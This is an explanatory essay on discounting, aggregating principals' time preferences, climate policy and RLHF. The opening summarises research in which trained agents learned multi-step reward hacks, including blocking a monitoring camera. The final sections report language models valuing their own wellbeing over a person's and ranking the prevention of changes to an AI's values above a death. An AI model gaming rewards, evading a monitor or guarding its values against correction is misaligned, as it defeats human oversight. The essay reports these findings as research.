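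MONA was tested in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, a model reviewing loan applications could pass information it wasn't supposed to use from one step to the next. The third was a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera that was monitoring it and then collect more reward than its designers intended. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced these multi-step tricks, and MONA prevented them without requiring the overseer to recognise them.

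MONA agents earn less of the reward that training measures, partly because they give up multi-step tricks that exploit it, and partly because they can't learn good long plans whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a faulty reward within a single step. The overseer still has to judge how much the future matters, by deciding how far ahead to look when approving an action and how much weight to give later outcomes.

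## Climate policy and principals who disagree about the future

Governments had to decide how much weight to give the future long before AI developers did, and the best-documented dispute about this is over climate policy. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage over centuries, so the case for it depends heavily on the discount rate. A $100 loss a century from now is worth about $37 today at a rate of 1 per cent a year, and about $2 at 4 per cent. A government using the lower rate should therefore be willing to pay nearly 19 times as much to prevent that loss as one using the higher rate.

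### Ramsey's rule

Economists usually build the rate from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey's work of 1928:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Delta (δ) is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of people's wellbeing only because it comes later. Eta (η) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If eta is 1, a pound is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the consumption, and if eta is 2, it is worth a hundred times as much.

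Suppose consumption grows by 2 per cent a year for a century, which makes people 7.2 times as rich. If eta is 1, an extra pound then does them 1/7.2 as much good as it would do us, and if eta is 2, about 1/52 as much. Those reductions come to about 2 and 4 per cent a year, which is eta times the growth rate g, and the discount rate is that figure plus delta.

Growth is an empirical forecast, although nobody can forecast it well over a century. Delta is mainly an ethical judgement. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", though he included a rate for it in some of his calculations. Part of delta can also be empirical, if it allows for the chance that nobody will be left to benefit.

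Eta is harder to classify because a single number represents aversion to risk, to inequality between people alive today, and to inequality between generations. Economists can estimate aversion to risk from the insurance people buy, but they can't infer from it how much a poor person today should give up for a richer person in 2126.

### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government. It recommended strong and immediate action costing about 1 per cent of world output. Stern saw no ethical justification for giving future people's welfare less weight, so he set pure time preference at zero and added 0.1 per cent a year for the risk of human extinction, which amounts to nearly a one in ten chance over a century. His eta was 1. William Nordhaus, whose models of the climate and the economy are among the most widely used, replied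 in 2007 with a delta of 1.5 per cent and an eta of 2.

| | Delta | Eta | Rate if growth is 2% | Value today of a loss of 100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | 12.5 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | 0.5 |

Stern's growth forecasts varied between scenarios, so his discount rates ranged from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent. Nordhaus's discount rate falls over time because growth slows in his model.

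At 2 per cent growth, delta accounts for 1.4 of the 3.4 percentage points between the two rates, and eta accounts for the other 2. The dispute is therefore only partly about whether future generations matter less, though people often describe it that way. A high eta is egalitarian. It makes a planner reluctant to take from the poor to give to the rich, and in these forecasts future people are richer. If climate change made people poorer instead, a high eta would favour future people. With consumption falling by 1 per cent a year, Nordhaus's parameters give a rate of −0.5 per cent, so a later loss counts for more than the same loss today.

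Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to choose the numbers. Stern argued for his on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus chose his to make the discount rate match the returns people earn on investments. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) makes the same distinction between market-based rates and a normative use of Ramsey's rule.

The best argument for discounting at market rates is that the money could be invested instead. Suppose spending 10 now would prevent a loss of 100 in a century. If the government instead invested the 10 at 5.5 per cent, it would have about 2,100 by then and could compensate the people who suffered the loss twenty times over. That is a good reason not to spend the 10 on cutting emissions, provided that the government actually sets up the fund, that nobody spends it on anything else for a hundred years, and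 that money can make up for the damage. If the government would otherwise spend the 10 on itself, the comparison with the fund is irrelevant.

Market rates also reflect what people do with their own money over their own lives, which may not match what they think they owe to others. Richer people also have more influence on these rates. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, study a market in which people with different constant discount rates and different incomes bid for payoffs at future dates. The price of each payoff depends on whoever values it most after adjusting for income, so the most patient people set the prices of the most distant payoffs. Anyone who adopts a market rate therefore implicitly adopts a way of combining people's preferences, and it leaves out people who aren't born yet because they can't bid.

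Most specialists fall between Stern and Nordhaus. Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The experts' preferred long-term rates ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.3. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but the mean was 1.1 per cent. The experts agreed much more about which long-term rates were acceptable. More than three-quarters would accept 2 per cent, and over 90 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. Only a minority gave answers that fitted Ramsey's rule, so the formula leaves out reasons that many of the experts had.

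### The rate American agencies use

Until late 2023, American agencies weighing the costs and benefits of new regulations followed the 2003 version of Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They discounted effects on consumption at 3 per cent a year and effects on investment at 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, a loss of $100 a century from now counts as about 12 cents today.

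In November 2023 OMB replaced both rates with a default of 2 per cent, after proposing 1.7 per cent in a draft. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new text did not apply to proposed rules until 1 March 2024, so few agencies can have used 2 per cent in 2023.

The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) uses a vaccine that prevents a cancer in women to show how much the change mattered. More than 99 per cent of women would never have developed the cancer, but the longer lives are worth an average of at least about $4,500 per vaccinated person at the time the benefit arrives. If that is 40 years after the injection, the vaccine is worth about $2,040 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, $1,380 at 3 per cent and $300 at 7 per cent. A health department that had to pay $500 a dose would buy it at 2 or 3 per cent but not at 7 per cent.

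The 2023 text also set lower rates for the distant future. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the rate stayed at 2.0 per cent for effects up to 2079 and then fell gradually to 1.1 per cent for effects between 2164 and 2172. The usual reason for a falling rate is uncertainty about the right one. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 4 per cent, a loss of 100 in a century is worth either 37 or 2 today, an average of 19.5, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.65 per cent. The implied rate for each single year falls from about 2.5 per cent at the start to 1.15 per cent after a century, because by then the low-rate case accounts for almost all of the average value.

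The 2 per cent rate lasted less than a year in practice. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, and OMB did so in February. The rates for regulatory analysis in 2026 are therefore 3 and 7 per cent again. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes the Environmental Protection Agency telling its staff to follow the change. OMB (2026) issued new discount rates in March that are easily confused with these, but they are for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, and OMB states that they don't apply to regulatory analysis.

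OIRA, the office within OMB that reviews regulations, uses a 7 per cent discount rate for its running account of what new rules cost and what repealed rules save. Under its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a continuing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it starts in 2025 and $163 million if it starts in 2027. OIRA argues that the rate doesn't favour costs over savings, since either may come first. This is fair for an account that contains only costs and savings. But the costs of a climate rule reliably come before its benefits, so a high rate shrinks the benefits more than the costs.

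### Discounting in an AI model of climate negotiations

Researchers have started to put reinforcement learning agents into these economic models. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams et al., 2022) presents RICE-N, which builds on RICE, a model by Nordhaus that divides the world into regions. Each region in RICE-N is an agent that learns how much to save, how far to cut emissions and what tariffs to charge, and the regions can negotiate agreements. They act every five years for a century.

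The agents' rewards come from a utility function over consumption, and its curve already makes an extra pound count for less in a rich future. The discount factor, gamma, therefore corresponds only to delta in Ramsey's rule, not to the whole discount rate. With five-year steps, Stern's delta of 0.1 per cent is a gamma of 0.995, and Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent is a gamma of about 0.928. An engineer who tried 0.99 and 0.9, both common settings, would be close to Stern with the first and discounting much more heavily than Nordhaus with the second, since 0.9 means a delta of 2.1 per cent. Wellbeing at the end of the century would keep 82 per cent of its weight at 0.99 and 12 per cent at 0.9. If the reward came from an economic model that had already discounted it, training with any gamma below 1 would discount it twice.

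Limiting the run to a century also affects how much of the future counts, as the five-year limit does in the liver score. With Stern's delta, a model that stops after a hundred years leaves out over 90 per cent of the total weight on wellbeing, compared with about 23 per cent with Nordhaus's delta. A designer could set gamma exactly as Stern would and still get an agent that ignores most of the future, unless the final reward includes an estimate of wellbeing after the run ends.

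A central planner also has to decide how much weight to give each region's utility. In RICE-N, each agent instead pursues its own region's utility, so a region's influence on the outcome depends on its bargaining power. Suppose a planner weights two regions equally, and people consume $50,000 a year in one and $2,000 in the other. With an eta of 1, a dollar of flood damage in the poor region counts 25 times as much as one in the rich region, and with an eta of 2 it counts 625 times as much. The planner would therefore want to send large sums from the rich region to the poor one, regardless of climate change.

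Nordhaus's RICE avoids this with Negishi weights, which are larger for richer regions by just enough to make a dollar count the same everywhere. This keeps the model from recommending transfers that no government would make. But it treats inequality inconsistently, because eta still lowers the weight of people who will be rich in 2126 but no longer raises the weight of people who are poor now. As Xie notes, the 2023 version of Circular A-4 instead recommended distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to someone poorer.

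### Adding up people who discount differently

A system that serves both Stern and Nordhaus could use neither man's rate and combine their preferences instead. The standard result on combining preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and that the group's do too. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that

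group utility = constant + w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + …

where each u is one person's utility and each w is a fixed weight. The theorem doesn't say what the weights are. They can even be negative, as Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out, so a group could count a sociopath's wishes against an option. The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, which people arguing about the climate often don't.

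Suppose that two people receive the same rewards, but one has a discount factor of 0.5 per step and the other 0.9. If the group weights them equally, it values a reward *t* steps away in proportion to 0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ. Delaying a reward from now to the next step multiplies its value by (0.5 + 0.9)/2, or 0.70, while delaying it from step 10 to step 11 multiplies its value by about 0.90, because the less patient person contributes almost nothing to the total by then.

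The group's plans can therefore reverse, even though each member is time-consistent. Offered 10 at step 10 or 12 at step 11, the group plans to wait, since 12 × 0.90 is 10.8, which is more than 10. When step 10 arrives and the group adds up its members' preferences again, the 12 is worth only 8.4, so the group takes the 10.

Harsanyi's theorem holds on each of those days taken separately. The difficulty comes from using the same weights every day. Suppose the group ranks plans with fixed weights w₁ and w₂ and has a single discount factor γ of its own. Seen from one step earlier, the first person's part of the total shrinks by γ₁ and the second person's by γ₂. The two totals rank every plan alike only if

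w₁ × γ₁ = w₁ × γ and w₂ × γ₂ = w₂ × γ

and if both people count for something, γ₁ and γ₂ must be equal. Chambers and colleagues credit two earlier papers, by Zuber in 2011 and by Jackson and Yariv in 2015, with showing the same conflict between adding up preferences and time consistency.

### A reward that depends on the past

Pitis proved a version of this for reinforcement learning. If an agent has several principals or several goals, and their discount factors may differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent their combined preferences and also satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions and time consistency.

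In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for only one day. But the next day the agent faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up following the worst of the four plans.

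To fix this, the agent can multiply the weight on each goal by that goal's discount factor after each step. On the second day, play then has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again is now worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and working is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent goes to work as planned. Its reward now depends on the past, but it needs to remember only one extra number per goal. When the discount factors are constant, those numbers depend only on how much time has passed, so the agent needs to keep track only of the time.

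This solves the agent's problem on the first day but neglects the preferences people will have later. The ratio between the two weights grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, so after ten steps work counts about 360 times as much as play. From then on, a person with the impatient preferences would have almost no say, even though on day ten they will care about that day as much as they now care about today. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and argues that a generation shouldn't be "stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". In 2126, a climate planner that had followed the rule since 2026 would still be acting on the preferences of the people of 2026.

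He offers two compromises. The agent could restore the original weights every N steps, so that each decision-maker controls only a limited period. Or it could let old weights fade gradually in favour of current ones, which he calls historical discounting. He tested historical discounting on an agent whose tastes change over the first ten steps, from wanting to play every day to wanting an occasional day off.

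| Share of the old weights kept at each step | Best plan | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

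The first decision-maker loses almost nothing if 98 per cent of the old weights are kept, and later ones eventually get the days off they want. The first decision-maker discounts the far future heavily, so losing control of it matters little to them, whereas someone with Stern's lower delta would lose much more.

### Alice and Bob's hotel

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, take the sum of everyone's discounted rewards as the goal and ask how an agent can maximise it. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them $1 million in that year and then brings each of them $6 million a year for ever. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would. Working out the values in millions of dollars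 gives:

| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The total is highest if they wait two years. An agent that looks only at the current state of the hotel can't carry this out, because the hotel looks the same in every year before the expansion. It has to count. If it added up the owners' preferences afresh each year, it would always decide to wait two more years and would never expand. Tossing coins helps a little. An agent that expands with a probability of one quarter each year gets an expected total of 13.67, more than it can get without either memory or chance. (The paper assigns the quarter to carrying on as before, but its own payoffs give 13.67 only if the quarter is the chance of expanding.)

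Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always a best strategy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far, and involves no randomness. After a finite number of steps, this strategy follows the plan that is best for the most patient principal, using the other principals' preferences only to break ties. Their algorithm finds that final plan first, then works backwards through the earlier steps, where the less patient principals still have enough weight to change the decision.

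The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, as long as the discount factors aren't too close together. When they are close, the less patient person's influence takes a long time to fade. In one family of problems, factors of about 0.526 and 0.524 require 762 steps of planning, while factors of 0.50251 and 0.50249 require 120,324. Requiring a strategy without memory makes the problem harder. Deciding whether any such strategy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even for two principals who receive identical rewards, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

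In tests on randomly generated problems, an ordinary desktop computer handled up to 2,000 states, and 101 principals when there were 30 states. It also handled 100,000 states with six principals, not counting the time to find the final plan, which is the slowest step. Each state had only two actions, so these tests provide little evidence about performance on a climate model with continuous choices for dozens of regions.

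The paper doesn't argue enough for its choice to add up discounted dollars. A dollar a year forever is worth 3 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob, so adding their totals gives more weight to Alice, the more patient owner. If we rescale each person's total so that this income is worth 1 to both, the best time to expand moves from two years to three. The same problem arose with Ann's and Ben's utility scales, but here the scale depends on the discount factor.

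Alice and Bob could also resolve their conflict through a buyout, though the example rules this out. Alice could pay Bob $5 million for his share, which is more than the hotel can ever be worth to him. After paying the full $2 million to expand, she would earn $12 million a year, and the deal would be worth $17 million to her overall. When principals can pay each other, their different discount factors are more an opportunity for trade than a conflict. But everyone has to be present to make a deal, and people who will live through the climate of 2126 can't lend us anything.

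### What each way out gives up

Averaging discount factors is the same as adding up utilities with fixed weights, so it never rejects an option that everyone prefers. However, it is time-inconsistent unless the agent also remembers when it started. The most patient person also largely determines how the group values the distant future. If one person discounts at 1 per cent a year and another at 4, a loss of 100 a century from now counts as 19.5 today under an equal-weight average, and 18.5 of that comes from the first person.

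The geometric mean avoids reversals. For discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 it is the square root of 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.67, at every step. Chambers and colleagues prove that a weighted geometric mean is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- if everyone prefers one single reward at one date to another single reward at another date, so does the group
- the group's comparison of two dates depends only on how its members compare those two dates
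- reapplying the rule later doesn't reverse a plan

The first condition covers only single rewards, so the group can still reject a combination of rewards and costs that both people want. Suppose someone offers them 48 now and 100 in two steps, in exchange for 140 one step from now. The offer is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 to the impatient person and 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 to the patient one. At the geometric mean it is worth 48 − 93.9 + 45, or about −0.9, so the group turns it down. Chambers and colleagues say that the rule makes most sense for single dated rewards. The rule is therefore a poor fit for climate policies, which are long streams of costs and benefits. It also assumes that people disagree only about discounting and not about the rewards.

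One agreed rate has the same defect, since any single discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9 rules out some offer that both people would accept. A single rate is simple, consistent and easy to check, and the experts' willingness to accept 2 per cent suggests that agreement is possible. But a single rate can hide how much people disagree. *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist, 2024) collects objections from several peer reviewers of the draft circular, including Cary Coglianese, who warned that a single default would convey "a false sense of precision and certainty". Blomquist wanted at least one alternative rate, partly because many people face rates much higher than the draft's 1.7 per cent.

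In theory, people's discount rates could converge. Chambers and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Millner, which assumes that each person admits a small chance of later being persuaded of a different rate. Under that assumption, everyone comes to agree on a rate for the distant future, close to the lowest that any of them would otherwise have used. This would favour Stern, but only if people accept that their own rate could be wrong.

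An agent could also act only when a plan is better at every discount rate its principals hold. If the rates run from 1 to 4 per cent, it would spend 1 now to prevent a loss of 100 in a century, because the loss is worth about 2 today even at the highest rate. The rule doesn't settle whether to spend 10. This approach respects every principal and avoids reversals, but it leaves many choices open, including the whole hotel case, where every delay helps Bob and hurts Alice. When the agent doesn't act on the climate, the result is more warming, which the least patient principal would have chosen anyway.

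Finally, a group can leave itself free to reverse its plans. Every later decision-maker then keeps a say, which a democracy may well want. But nobody can rely on the plan, and the result can be worse by everyone's standards, as it is for the agent that plays every day. The harm depends on whether the early steps are useful without the later ones. A government that abandons a home insulation programme halfway still has half the homes insulated, but one that abandons a half-built nuclear power station has paid for something that will never produce electricity.

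## Language models: learned utilities and public input

Unlike Stern and Nordhaus, who could write down the numbers they disagreed about, the people whose preferences shape a chatbot can't express them as numbers, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gives the example of two language models that each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No program can mark one poem right and the other wrong, but most readers can pick the one they like better. Developers therefore collect many such choices, fit a utility function to them and train the chatbot to score highly on it. Many people make decisions that affect the function, but nobody directly decides what it contains.

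### From pairs of answers to a reward

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model, which learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, is usually a language model adapted to produce a single number for each answer. Developers assume that these numbers relate to the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

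Here r is the reward. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60 per cent of people pick A, the best fit puts A's reward about 0.41 above B's. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

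The formula suits one person who has a single scale of value and sometimes makes mistakes. When developers pool many people's choices and 60 people prefer one option while 40 prefer another, the formula treats them as one person who picks the second option 40 per cent of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the result the utility function of a "mythical" user.

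An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to raise the average reward of its answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the goal becomes

average reward − λ × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is 0.41 higher. With λ at 1, the best policy gives A 60 per cent of the time, the same as the split among people. With λ at 0.1, it gives A 98 per cent of the time. An engineer may lower λ just to make training more effective, but the minority will then almost never get the answer it prefers.

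### Who compares, and under what instructions

The result also depends on who makes the comparisons. OpenAI reported in 2022 that about 40 contractors made them for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, and that the contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73 per cent of comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. If the company trains the chatbot on their feedback, it mentions the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but a poor student may never learn how to afford college. The reward model can't correct for this because it is given only the prompts and answers, not the income of the person giving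 feedback.

The instructions given to the people comparing answers matter too. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which people had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half separately and on the two combined, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

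| Training data | Share of jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people about which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the two halves therefore sets a trade-off between helpfulness and safety that nobody chose. To avoid this, the researchers learn a range of scores for each answer and judge it by a score near the bottom of the range. This risk-averse method marks down answers that do well under one instruction but badly under the other. In one version, the harmful answer scored higher in only 13.4 per cent of jailbreaks, while agreement about helpfulness fell only to 66.2 per cent.

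Even one person following one instruction may not have a fixed utility function to recover. Lambert points out that people's preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row, and that the way the choices appear on screen affects what people pick.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

In an invented example, 100 people compare two answers to a question about debt. Answer A is short and friendly. Answer B also explains how to apply for debt relief, which 40 of the people badly need.

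| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who mildly prefer A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 people who strongly prefer B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, although B has the higher average utility. The data would look the same if the 40 barely cared. (The averages assume that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, which is as disputable here as it was for Ann and Ben.)

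People choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, so their inconsistency reveals something about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies differences in utility by a number β that measures how decisive people are. With β at 5, the 60 pick A only 62 per cent of the time, while the 40 pick B 98 per cent of the time. B then wins about 62 per cent of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. A wins only if β is above about 16, when even mild preferences lead to fairly consistent choices. Raters who always choose consistently therefore reveal less about the strength of their preferences than raters who don't, though developers usually want consistent raters.

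### RLHF as a voting rule

With more than two answers, RLHF behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it would win against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count if every pair is equally likely to be compared.

Suppose the developers add a vague answer, C, to the debt example. The 60 rank the answers A, B, C, the 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses according to their ranking. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C, averaging 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, averaging 70 per cent. B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The change raises average utility in this case, but it happened only because the developers added a poor answer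 that the 40 still preferred to A. Whoever decides which answers people compare can therefore affect which one wins.

The 60 could put A first again by falsely ranking B last. B would then win only 40 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, and A would come first with 60 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives people this incentive to misreport. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do so, but a company or political group that could supply feedback in bulk might.

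They also proved that if people always choose the answer they prefer, no method can reliably rank answers by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. Asking people how much they care could remedy this, but it would make exaggeration easier. It is also not obvious that stronger preferences should always count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

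### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues calculated how bad the loss of information can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility a chatbot could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 5 means that people may end up with a fifth of the average utility they could have had. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

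(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. The proof uses a small minority that cares a lot and a large majority that hardly cares. With β at 10, suppose 4.8 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the data give no hint of which answer is special, even though its average utility is five times as high as any other's.

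RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the chatbot may move from the original model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and it never exceeds the square of the figure above. That square is 25 when β is 10. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

The problem arises when the comparisons often include answers that the chatbot can hardly ever give. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. Two people in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from the others. Against C, B wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and A only 2.2 times, because the few people who prefer B reliably pick it. If direct comparisons between A and B are rare enough, B gets a higher reward than A. If the chatbot has to stay close to an original model that almost never gives C, it will then learn to give B instead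 of A, and average utility will be about 500 times lower than if it gave A.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It treats training as a game between two chatbots, each trying to give answers that people prefer to the other's. Training ends with a chatbot that no other within the permitted distance can beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum.

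These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how much welfare any actual chatbot loses. They also take average utility as the goal, which someone who gives priority to the worst-off would reject. But they show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind isn't enough to fix the problem.

### The price of a longer answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token counts as a step. A reward model normally scores only the finished answer, so a discount factor (gamma) below 1 would shrink the reward of longer answers. At a gamma of 0.999 per token, a 200-token answer would keep 82 per cent of its reward and a 1,000-token answer 37 per cent. Discounting would also shrink the penalty for a bad answer as it got longer, just as it shrinks the AI Clinician's penalty for a death that is postponed. The zero point of these rewards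 is arbitrary, yet where it was set would affect how long the answers are. OpenAI avoided this problem with InstructGPT by not discounting.

Developers can instead put a price on length directly, which matters most for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi k1.5 describes a penalty based on several attempts at the same problem. Each correct attempt gets a length score of

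0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

which the developers multiply by a weight and add to the reward. Wrong attempts get the score only if it is negative. If the attempts range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, an extra 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.25. If they range from 1,000 to 3,000, the same 1,000 tokens lowers it by 0.5, so the price of time depends on how much the attempts happen to vary. DAPO, a 2025 training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, charges nothing for the first 16,384 tokens, then raises the penalty steadily until it reaches a full point at 20,480.

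Suppose a simpler, hypothetical scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.02 points for every 1,000 tokens. Another 5,000 tokens of reasoning would subtract 0.1 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. That threshold may be reasonable for a crossword clue, but few people would accept an extra one in ten chance of error in a drug dose to save a minute or two.

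### Measuring a chatbot's own preferences

RLHF fits a utility function to people's choices, but the finished chatbot may make choices that fit a different one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the utility functions that fit models' own choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, and swapped the options in half of the repeats because a model with no clear preference often gives the same letter every time.

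The researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of the 125,000 possible pairs and fitted utilities to the replies. Their formula resembles Bradley-Terry, but gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single value. To measure coherence, they tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had left out. The utilities predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50 per cent for a program that replied at random. More capable models were generally more coherent. The largest ones preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in under 1 per cent of the triples tested. More capable models also tended to value a gamble at closer to its expected utility.

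Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates by varying the number of lives or other goods in an outcome, and found some disturbing preferences. GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as equal to about ten in the United States, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that asking the model directly about such rankings may produce a denial.

The size of these exchange rates depends heavily on the method. For each good, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of units. If a is 1 for two countries, a gap of 2.3 between their utilities gives an exchange rate of ten to one. If a is 0.25, meaning that the number of lives has little effect on the model's utilities, a gap of about 0.6 is enough. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a fairly slight preference between countries can look like a willingness to sacrifice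 ten people in one country for one in the other. The ranking of countries may still reflect a real bias, but the figure of ten is much less reliable.

To study time discounting, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential one fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for more capable models. The researchers conclude that larger models put considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a curve doesn't show this. A hyperbolic weight of 1/(1 + t), with t in months, is under 2 per cent after five years, while an exponential discount factor of 0.99 per month gives a weight of 55 per cent. Choices about money also reflect interest rates and inflation, so they are a poor guide to how a model would weigh later harm to people.

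### Preferences that change with the task

Mazeika and colleagues checked that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, changed the labels or put them after unrelated programming work. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead, comparing the choices five models made while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script with the choices they made without a writing task.

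The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed across the five tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities differed by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme tasks, while the typical difference between two tasks was a factor of about 1.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script and in none in the other three tasks.

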